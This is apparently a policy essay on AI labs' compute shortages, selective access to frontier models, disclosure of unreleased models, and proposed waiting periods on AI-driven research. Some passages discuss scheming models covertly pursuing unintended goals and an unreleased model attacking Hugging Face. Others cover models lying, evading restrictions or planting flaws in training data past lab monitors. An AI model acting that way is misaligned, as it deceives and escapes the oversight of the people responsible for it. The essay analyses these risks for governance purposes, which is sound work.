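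Rented chips are a less secure advantage than owned ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Much of the replacement capacity won't have arrived by then. Anthropic's other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centres through other partners, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five years.

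Google is in the most comfortable position because it designs its own chips, uses them to develop its own models and provides them to Anthropic. It therefore gains from a shortage whichever lab has the better model. Nobody else can take its chips away, though it still has to decide whether its own researchers or Anthropic will make better use of each one.

A very large difference in compute is harder to overcome. Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three quarters of its capacity in 2025, and a better model could make up for that. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic that year. Epoch AI thinks export controls and China's limited chip production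 make the gap between American and Chinese labs unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that it could widen. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has said it may already be widening.

### Customers and start-ups

Most customers don't develop AI models, but many compete with someone who uses one. In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that only a select group will soon have access to the best AI, for three reasons: labs will restrict strong models to prevent misuse, theft and distillation; they will have too little compute to serve everyone; and the US government, once it has a say in who gets a model, will use that power for its own purposes.

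Leicht expects each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, and then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else might get it a few months later, and only through limited products such as a chatbot, with too few tokens to use it fully. By then, the next model would already be moving through the same stages.

Security start-ups were among the first to lose out. Those that were not Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview had to compete with companies that could find software flaws much faster. The general release of Fable 5 in June did not solve this problem, because requests involving hacking mostly went to an older model. Start-ups still needed Anthropic's approval, as well as money, to use its strongest models for this work.

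People without access can still benefit. When a partner uses Mythos to repair a web browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer. Scarcity can also help the developers of slightly weaker models, since customers who keep reaching a usage limit have a good reason to try a cheaper competitor. Ojha argues that labs short of compute favour their strategic customers and quietly give everyone else slower or less reliable service. If so, a shortage could ruin a small company while barely affecting a big one with a long contract.

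One reply to Leicht is that AI keeps getting cheaper, so everyone will soon have what a few have now. This is a good answer for many purposes. A company sorting invoices needs only a good enough model and loses little if a bank has a better one. If open models stay about four months behind, the company won't have to wait long for today's best abilities.

Leicht answers that getting this year's model at a low price is little help when a competitor or an attacker may have next year's. This is right for cybersecurity, and perhaps for trading and some research, where the result depends on being better than someone else. Leicht also claims that the best models keep getting more expensive and that "Mythos 2" would not be cheaper than Mythos, but the prices suggest otherwise. In June, the successor to Mythos Preview cost $50 per million output tokens, less than half the preview's price, and Mythos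 5.2 starts at $40. Customers may still pay more in total, because agents use so many tokens. Only vetted organisations can buy Mythos 5.2, so Leicht's prediction about selective access has held up better than the one about price.

General access has also been less scarce than Leicht feared in May. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.6 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, and they got Astra within days of the first partners. Leicht could still turn out to be right, because labs are holding back stronger models.

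### Countries outside the United States

A foreign government has less influence over these decisions than an American company does. Leicht warned that Washington might use access to AI as leverage in trade disputes, or give American companies first claim on scarce tokens. About a month later, the export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models worldwide, and when Mythos 5 returned, it went to a set of US organisations. The order showed how quickly a country could lose access, though it doesn't prove that Washington will use access as a bargaining tool.

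Leicht proposes four remedies. The first is to reduce the dangers that give labs and governments a reason to restrict access, for example by screening orders for the biological materials needed to make weapons and by improving security at data centres abroad. The second is to build many more data centres, which would help if the obstacle is a shortage of compute, but not if the lab or the US government is worried about the model.

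Under the third proposal, American allies would offer data centres cheap energy in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. If the AI companies broke the agreement, the country could cut off the power and the companies would lose what they had spent on construction, so they would lobby Washington against export restrictions. The lobbying could work well if the government wanted restrictions for minor reasons, but it would probably be much less effective against a serious security order. Also, no country would want to turn off a data centre that its own hospitals and companies depend on.

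A guarantee of "frontier" access would also be hard to enforce. A lab could provide its best public model and claim to have kept its promise while its own staff used something much stronger. The contract would need to compare the country's access with what the lab's staff or its American customers get, and someone would have to check that the lab was complying.

Leicht's last remedy is a fallback in case the others fail. It includes some ability to build AI, though Leicht doubts that middle powers could match the leaders. Open models already provide part of this fallback, because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has downloaded. But Epoch AI notes that many of the organisations developing open models are Chinese, which some governments would find awkward, and that companies such as Alibaba and Meta have changed their positions on openness. Developers of open models also learn from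 the leaders' public models. If the leaders stop selling their best models, open models may fall further behind when other countries need them more.

### Do AI researchers expect public release?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave clear answers, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six were in between, for example because they thought it would depend on the company.

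The table lists the most common reasons on each side, with the number of interviews in which each came up.

| Reasons to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |

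One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, so a lab would do better to use its compute than to sell it. A researcher at a leading lab disagreed, arguing that labs know much less than their customers about every field except AI, and so have a lot to gain by selling to them.

The sample was small and far from random. The authors invited 182 people, and some of those who agreed had been recommended by earlier participants. One author did most of the analysis alone, using Claude to help sort the answers. Still, the interviews show that before Mythos, researchers already took competition and compute seriously as reasons for secrecy and mentioned both more often than security.

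About a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models that their own staff used heavily for AI research, so the researchers who expected public release were right about that generation. The ten who expected internal use may be right about the next one. One interviewee, a start-up founder, argued that labs couldn't afford to hold models back because they "need to raise another $20 billion every year". That argument is weaker for Anthropic now that it has more than $140 billion in cash, investments and credit, although it still has to pay for the compute it has ordered.

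## Should labs disclose capabilities they have not deployed?

People who want labs to be more open about unreleased models may be asking for any of three things: reports on what the models can do, access for selected outsiders, or public release. These differ greatly in what they would reveal and how much they would cost, so an objection to one is often weak when applied to another.

| Demand | What outsiders would learn | Main risks | Compute needed |
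|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | The lab's own account of its models | Helping rivals, misleading claims | Very little |
| Selected access | How the models do on outsiders' own tasks | Leaks, theft, dependence on the lab | Up to a few percent of a large lab's total |
| Public release | How the models behave with millions of users | Misuse, distillation | From one rack to most of a lab's capacity |

### The case for reports

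In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues worry about two dangers that could arise before any release. A lab might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to help build its successors. Or a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might gain enormous economic and political power before the public noticed. A risk report published on release day would be too late for either.

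They recommend several layers of protection, in the hope that one layer will catch problems that another misses. A lab would test a model for scheming before staff use it, and limit who can use it and for what. A board and a technical team would supervise internal use, and the lab would plan with governments for emergencies. Before internal deployment, the lab would write a system card covering the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures. It would show the card to cleared staff and relevant government agencies, but would not have to publish it.

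The paper addresses these recommendations to companies and suggests that governments could offer energy and better security in return for the information. That could appeal to a lab short of compute, because new data centres often have to wait for power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is less satisfied with telling only a few officials. In his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first company to build an AI that matches top human experts would keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. A few dozen people might have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks such a small group would probably miss problems that a wider scientific community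 would catch, and would hold far too much power. He previously favoured secrecy because he expected openness to intensify the race between labs.

Outsiders sometimes notice what a lab misses. OpenAI didn't learn that its unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face made the attack public. A confidential system card would give officials some warning, but it wouldn't do much about the concentration of power if those officials were part of the small group holding it. Publishing the main results and giving agencies the dangerous details would address more of Kokotajlo's concern.

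Compute is hardly an obstacle to reporting. Suppose a lab tests a model on 200 tasks, six times each, and each run uses 5 million tokens. The tests would use 6 billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at $50 per million. Preparing the tasks and checking the answers would probably cost more, but a careful lab needs most of this work for its own decisions.

### Two precedents

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that a lab can describe a model in detail without selling it to the public. Anthropic disclosed when staff received the model, what it could do to operating systems and browsers, and why access was restricted. But Anthropic published the card six weeks after internal use began, when partners were about to get the model and after a leak had revealed its existence. The card is therefore a weaker precedent for models that never leave the lab. Anthropic also attributed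 the restriction largely to hacking, so readers who wanted to know the cost of serving the model had to rely on the leaked draft.

OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own research, *Research acceleration*, mostly described what the company was using its internal models for. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

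Besides the figures on staff usage, OpenAI published data on what its agents did at each stage of research, from choosing projects to communicating results. The agents' token use had grown in every category since January. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and researchers were asking for less help in one of the main internal support channels. OpenAI also included a chart of how its safety restrictions had affected research. Fortune called the picture "unusually granular".

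OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses of these measurements. Its supply of compute had also grown, which could explain some of the extra experiments, and its usage figures didn't cover every tool. An AI agent judged whether other agents had completed their tasks, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could distort the success rate a lot. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 10 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

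The report also doesn't compare test scores for OpenAI's best internal and public models, which would have been the most useful way to measure the gap between them. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its staff's usage was of unreleased models either. By 6 September, the date of the report, OpenAI was already using a model much stronger than Astra to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published a great deal about its research in the report, including about Astra, but left out the stronger model, which the public heard about two days later.

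A follow-up from OpenAI on 18 November covered researchers' own views, spending on agents relative to labour costs, and a capabilities index. Repeated reports are more valuable because readers can see trends and notice if a lab drops a measure that has become embarrassing. OpenAI says it will continue voluntarily, but thinks that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A requirement would be much more useful than a promise, because a company is most likely to stop reporting when the results are bad.

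### Numbers that outsiders can't check

Four days after the follow-up, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which disclosed something even closer to a trade secret. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is on text it has not seen. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, a perplexity of around 2.7.

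Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based partly on loss. A lab would not train past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which its chief science officer welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's overall capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's curve also includes one unreleased model from November. These charts are probably the most direct evidence either company has published of a gap between its internal and public models, because they show both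 on the same scale.

OpenAI measured loss on its own internal source code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Using private text makes sense because a lab's models may have already seen any public text during training. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each lab uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, and can't tell which company is ahead.

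Loss also leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a lab could make a model far more useful without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan therefore considers loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. A trusted evaluator could fix the problem of units by testing every lab's models on the same unpublished text, which would take very little compute. Measuring what reinforcement learning had added would still require harder tests of what the models can do.

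A reader might reasonably suspect that labs talk about unreleased models mainly to impress investors and customers. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes the pattern as "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Some of the people responsible later moved to Anthropic. Altman's 2025 claim that OpenAI had better models than it could serve is consistent with this suspicion.

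Mythos is a less convincing example because customers could test its successor nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement, except for the hacking skills that the classifiers blocked, and security partners could test those. A lab that exaggerates a model's capabilities risks embarrassment if the model later goes on sale. If the model stays internal, the lab can still publish results that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof, but it will naturally choose its best ones.

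Labs also have reasons to understate their capabilities, including fear of regulation. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one gave the impression that AI had sped up research less. Brinsa notes, in fairness to Anthropic, that the company thought its private estimate of a just under twofold speedup was more likely too high than too low. Outside evaluators can therefore help catch understatement as well as exaggeration, but they need more than public documents to do either properly.

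### Rivals, thieves and trade secrets

Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures help competitors see where it stands, but considers agreement on safety measures more urgent. Anthropic was more cautious in November, when it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. METR could only list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information they concealed.

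A month later, Anthropic published its loss curve, which Kaplan described as "responding in kind" to OpenAI. It is not clear whether METR's redacted evidence included this curve, but the exchange suggests that labs keep some information secret because they don't want to disclose it first. If every leading lab has to report at the same time, each discloses information but also learns about the others, so none falls behind just for being honest.

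A report can also describe results without revealing methods. Suppose Alder reports that its best internal model can complete tasks that take people 50 hours. Its rival Birch learns that such a model is possible, and may work harder or raise more money, but doesn't learn how to build one. Publishing a new training technique would help Birch much more, and selling access to the model would also let Birch distil it. An exciting demonstration probably spurs rivals more than a table of scores does, so a lab that publicizes its agents' successes has a weak case for arguing that a table would start a race.

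Theft is a more serious concern if a lab's report includes details such as where the lab keeps a model or which systems the model can break into. Labs could give those details privately to a government agency, though agencies also get hacked. A general capability score seems unlikely to help someone steal a model, except by confirming that it is worth stealing, which a foreign intelligence service would probably assume anyway.

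机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer. California's reporting duties apply only above 10^26. Unless the law counts operations differently from McCandlish, it might not cover some of the world's strongest models. A duty based on what a model can do, or how a lab uses it, therefore seems safer than one based on training compute alone.

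### Letting outside researchers use the best models

Outside researchers with access to a model can investigate their own questions, whereas a report covers only the questions the lab chose. They can also use the model to get more done.

The case for letting outsiders use the best models in their own work is that much of the world's safety research will happen outside the leading lab, including at the other big labs. Suppose the best public model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive and the best internal one twice as productive. Giving 1,000 outside researchers the internal model would then be worth as much as hiring another 333, and good researchers are hard to find. The benefit would be much greater if internal models pulled further ahead.

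Whether a lab can afford this depends on how much inference the outside researchers use. If 1,000 people each used $600 of inference a day, like OpenAI's median researcher, the total would be $219 million a year. At $7,000 a day, like OpenAI's heaviest users, it would be about $2.6 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. The researchers' use would therefore be around 0.5% of Anthropic's spending at the lower figure and 6.5% at the higher one.

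This comparison is rough because it mixes OpenAI's usage with Anthropic's spending, and because OpenAI valued the usage at customer prices, which could be much higher than what it costs a lab to provide the tokens. But a lab short of chips might have sold those tokens at full price, and an unreleased model may need more compute per token than any model the lab sells. Researchers also take some weekends off, so applying the figures to every day of the year slightly overstates the total. If the average were $3,000 a day, the earlier guess for OpenAI's staff, the total would be about $1.1 billion, or just under 3% of Anthropic's spending.

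Usage per person is also growing quickly, so a lab that promised outsiders the same budget as its staff could face a much larger bill in a year, although its compute supply would have grown too. But a lab that can provide the model to its own researchers can almost certainly provide it to a few hundred more people, particularly if charities or governments pay for the tokens. A shortage of compute is therefore a good reason to cap outsiders' usage, but not to refuse them access entirely.

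Security is a better reason for caution, since every account gives spies another way in. If 5,000 employees can use a model, letting in 1,000 outsiders raises the number of people to watch by a fifth. But the outsiders don't need the model's weights, and they could work on the lab's monitored machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. A careful lab should already guard against spies among its employees, so much of the work of making outside access safe would be useful anyway.

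Distillation is easier to limit. At $50 per million output tokens, $600 a day buys 12 million. A dishonest researcher who saved every one would need about eleven months to collect the 4 billion that can be enough to distil a reasoning model. At $7,000 a day, it would take about four weeks. So the heaviest users need closer monitoring, and a cap that protects a lab's compute also gives it some protection against copying.

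Letting outsiders retrain a model is riskier than letting them use it, because they might remove its safeguards or learn how the lab built it. Labs should probably let far fewer people retrain models than use them.

Access can also make outsiders less independent. A research group that relies on a lab's best model may hesitate to criticise the lab, and the lab may prefer to admit friendly groups. Confidentiality agreements may prevent researchers from telling anyone if they discover something alarming. It would help if an outside body chose the researchers and gave them access for a fixed period, which the lab could end early only for a security breach. Researchers would also need permission in advance to report serious dangers to the government. The lab would lose some control over who used its models, but the results would be much more credible.

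### Amodei's waiting period and Patel's amendment

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of the frontier more generally. Amodei is convinced that labs need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but he opposes stopping or pausing development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

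In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mostly a floor that states can exceed, and as opposing any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions but considers Anthropic's overall standards "woefully inadequate".

The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

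A lab would still do research with its older models during the wait. Suppose the new model doubles the speed of Alder's research and the old one multiplies it by 1.5. In three months Alder would do 4.5 months' worth of unaided research instead of six. If the new model made research 84 times as fast and the old one nine times, as in the forecast for February 2029 discussed earlier, Alder would do 27 months' worth instead of 252. A waiting period would therefore slow a lab fairly little today, but would slow it greatly if AI were doing nearly all the research. That is an advantage for a law that has to pass before anyone knows how fast progress will become.

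Patel supports the waiting period but proposes requiring labs to let the public use the model during it. No model could help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Patel hopes this would expose problems with models' behaviour, show the public and governments what AI can do, prevent the leading company from accumulating too much power, and reduce racing.

Patel would let labs take as long as they needed to build safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could even refuse to help with advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been out. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview, gives a rough estimate of what this would have meant in 2026, though training may not have finished on exactly that date.

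| Rule | When Mythos could have started helping to build its successor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 10 March |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days of public use, starting with Fable 5's launch | 7 September |

The last date assumes that Fable 5 stayed on the market, but Anthropic withdrew it within days because of the US government's export control order. If time off the market doesn't count toward the period Patel's rule requires, the rule would have delayed Anthropic even longer. Officials could then delay a lab's research by blocking its products, perhaps for reasons they had not published. A law could count that time when a government causes the withdrawal, though there would then be less public testing than Patel intends.

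### Is a model too dangerous for the public also too dangerous for research?

Patel responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that a lab should worry even more about letting a dangerous model build its successor. He compares withholding a model from the public but using it for AI research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with AI research. If a lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, the lab can't trust them to catch a group of agents planting flaws in the next model's training data.

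This argument is strong when the lab doubts that the model will behave well. A model that lies or evades its restrictions is probably more dangerous inside a lab, where it may have access to training code and security systems, than in a customer's chat window. Keeping it internal because it might misbehave makes little sense unless the lab also restricts what it can do internally.

When the danger comes from users, a model may be too risky to release but still safe enough to use internally. If a perfectly obedient model could design a bioweapon for anyone who asked, a lab could reasonably let 200 vetted researchers use it to improve training software and still refuse to sell it to the public. Internal use is also easier to monitor, because a lab can review its own researchers' work and tolerate many false alarms. A public service has to deal with millions of strangers, some of whom will keep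 rephrasing a dangerous request until it works. Public release therefore shares some problems with internal research but also has others of its own.

Patel can reply that the public version can do less than the internal one, just as Fable 5 did less than Mythos 5. But the more a lab removes, the less the public trial shows about the internal model. If the public version refuses to do AI research, users would learn little about how the full model behaves when it does that research, which is the use Patel considers most dangerous. Ninety days with Fable would be good evidence about Mythos's honesty in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about whether Mythos could safely train its successor.

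Release would also help rivals more than reporting or selected access would. A competitor could distil the public model during the 90 days when the lab couldn't use its own full version for research. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, so American competitors would also have to wait, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. If the public version refused to do AI research, a rival couldn't use it directly for that purpose, but could still copy its general abilities unless the lab's screening for distillation worked very well.

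However, Patel expects that without the rule, labs will stop releasing anything close to their best models. Preparing a product takes effort that could go into research, and each new release might provoke the public or the government by threatening another group of workers' jobs. A company that expects to make far more money from superintelligence than from today's products might prefer to improve its models in private. Patel's rule would require it to give the public a version before continuing to do so.

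Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks even Amodei's full programme falls well short (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). In Lifland's view, making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. The project favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. On that view, 90 days of public use might help win support for a pause, but would not give nearly enough time to make superintelligent AI safe.

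### What counts as a release when chips are short?

A lab without enough chips couldn't obey a law that required it to give everyone unlimited use of a large model, so the law would have to allow high prices or limits on use. A lab could exploit this by charging a price that almost nobody would pay, waiting 90 days, and claiming that the model had been public.

A rule that mentioned only availability and time would probably allow this. Suppose Alder charges $5,000 per million tokens. A 1,000-token answer would cost $5, so a journalist or an academic could ask a hundred questions for $500 and learn a lot about the model. But a research run of 31 million tokens, like the one Parekh describes at Anthropic, would cost $155,000, compared with $1,240 at $40 per million. Few outsiders could afford to do that kind of work with the model.

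A token release at a prohibitive price would serve some of Patel's aims, since it would reveal that the model existed and let critics test some of the lab's claims. It would do much less to uncover rare failures, which may appear only after millions of varied conversations, and almost nothing to reduce the advantage of a lab whose own staff use the model all day, so it shouldn't count as a release for those two purposes.

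GPT-4.5, by contrast, was expensive but available to any developer, and ordinary subscribers soon got some use of it through their plans. A high price that roughly reflects the cost of serving a model is quite different from one chosen to keep customers away. A law could require a lab to justify its price to an auditor, who would need confidential figures on serving costs.

Another option is to require labs to allow a minimum amount of outside use. This might take less compute than expected. In the earlier example, a rack running Alder's large model generates 80,000 tokens per second, or about 6.9 billion a day. Divided among a million people, that is nearly 7,000 tokens each, or around 5,000 words a day. Long prompts would reduce this a lot, and demand would peak at busy times, so Alder might need several racks. Even so, a lab with thousands of racks could spare enough compute for a real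 public trial with tight caps on use.

The minimum could also depend on how much the lab uses the model itself. If 1,000 of Alder's researchers each use $3,000 worth of tokens a day at $50 per million, together they use 60 billion tokens a day, which takes about nine racks. Requiring Alder to give outsiders a tenth as much would take roughly one more rack. If Alder then ran ten times as many agents internally, it would have to offer the public ten times as much. The rule would therefore limit the inference-budget gap along with the deployment lag.

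Alder could still try to meet the minimum by selling everything to one friendly company, or by serving users at night when nobody wanted the capacity. A cap on each customer's share and an allowance for ordinary subscribers would make this harder. The law would also have to define which internal uses count, since Alder might otherwise describe AI research as product development. Somebody would need access to the lab's usage records to check all this, so a duty to release models would work much better if evaluators were already embedded in the lab.
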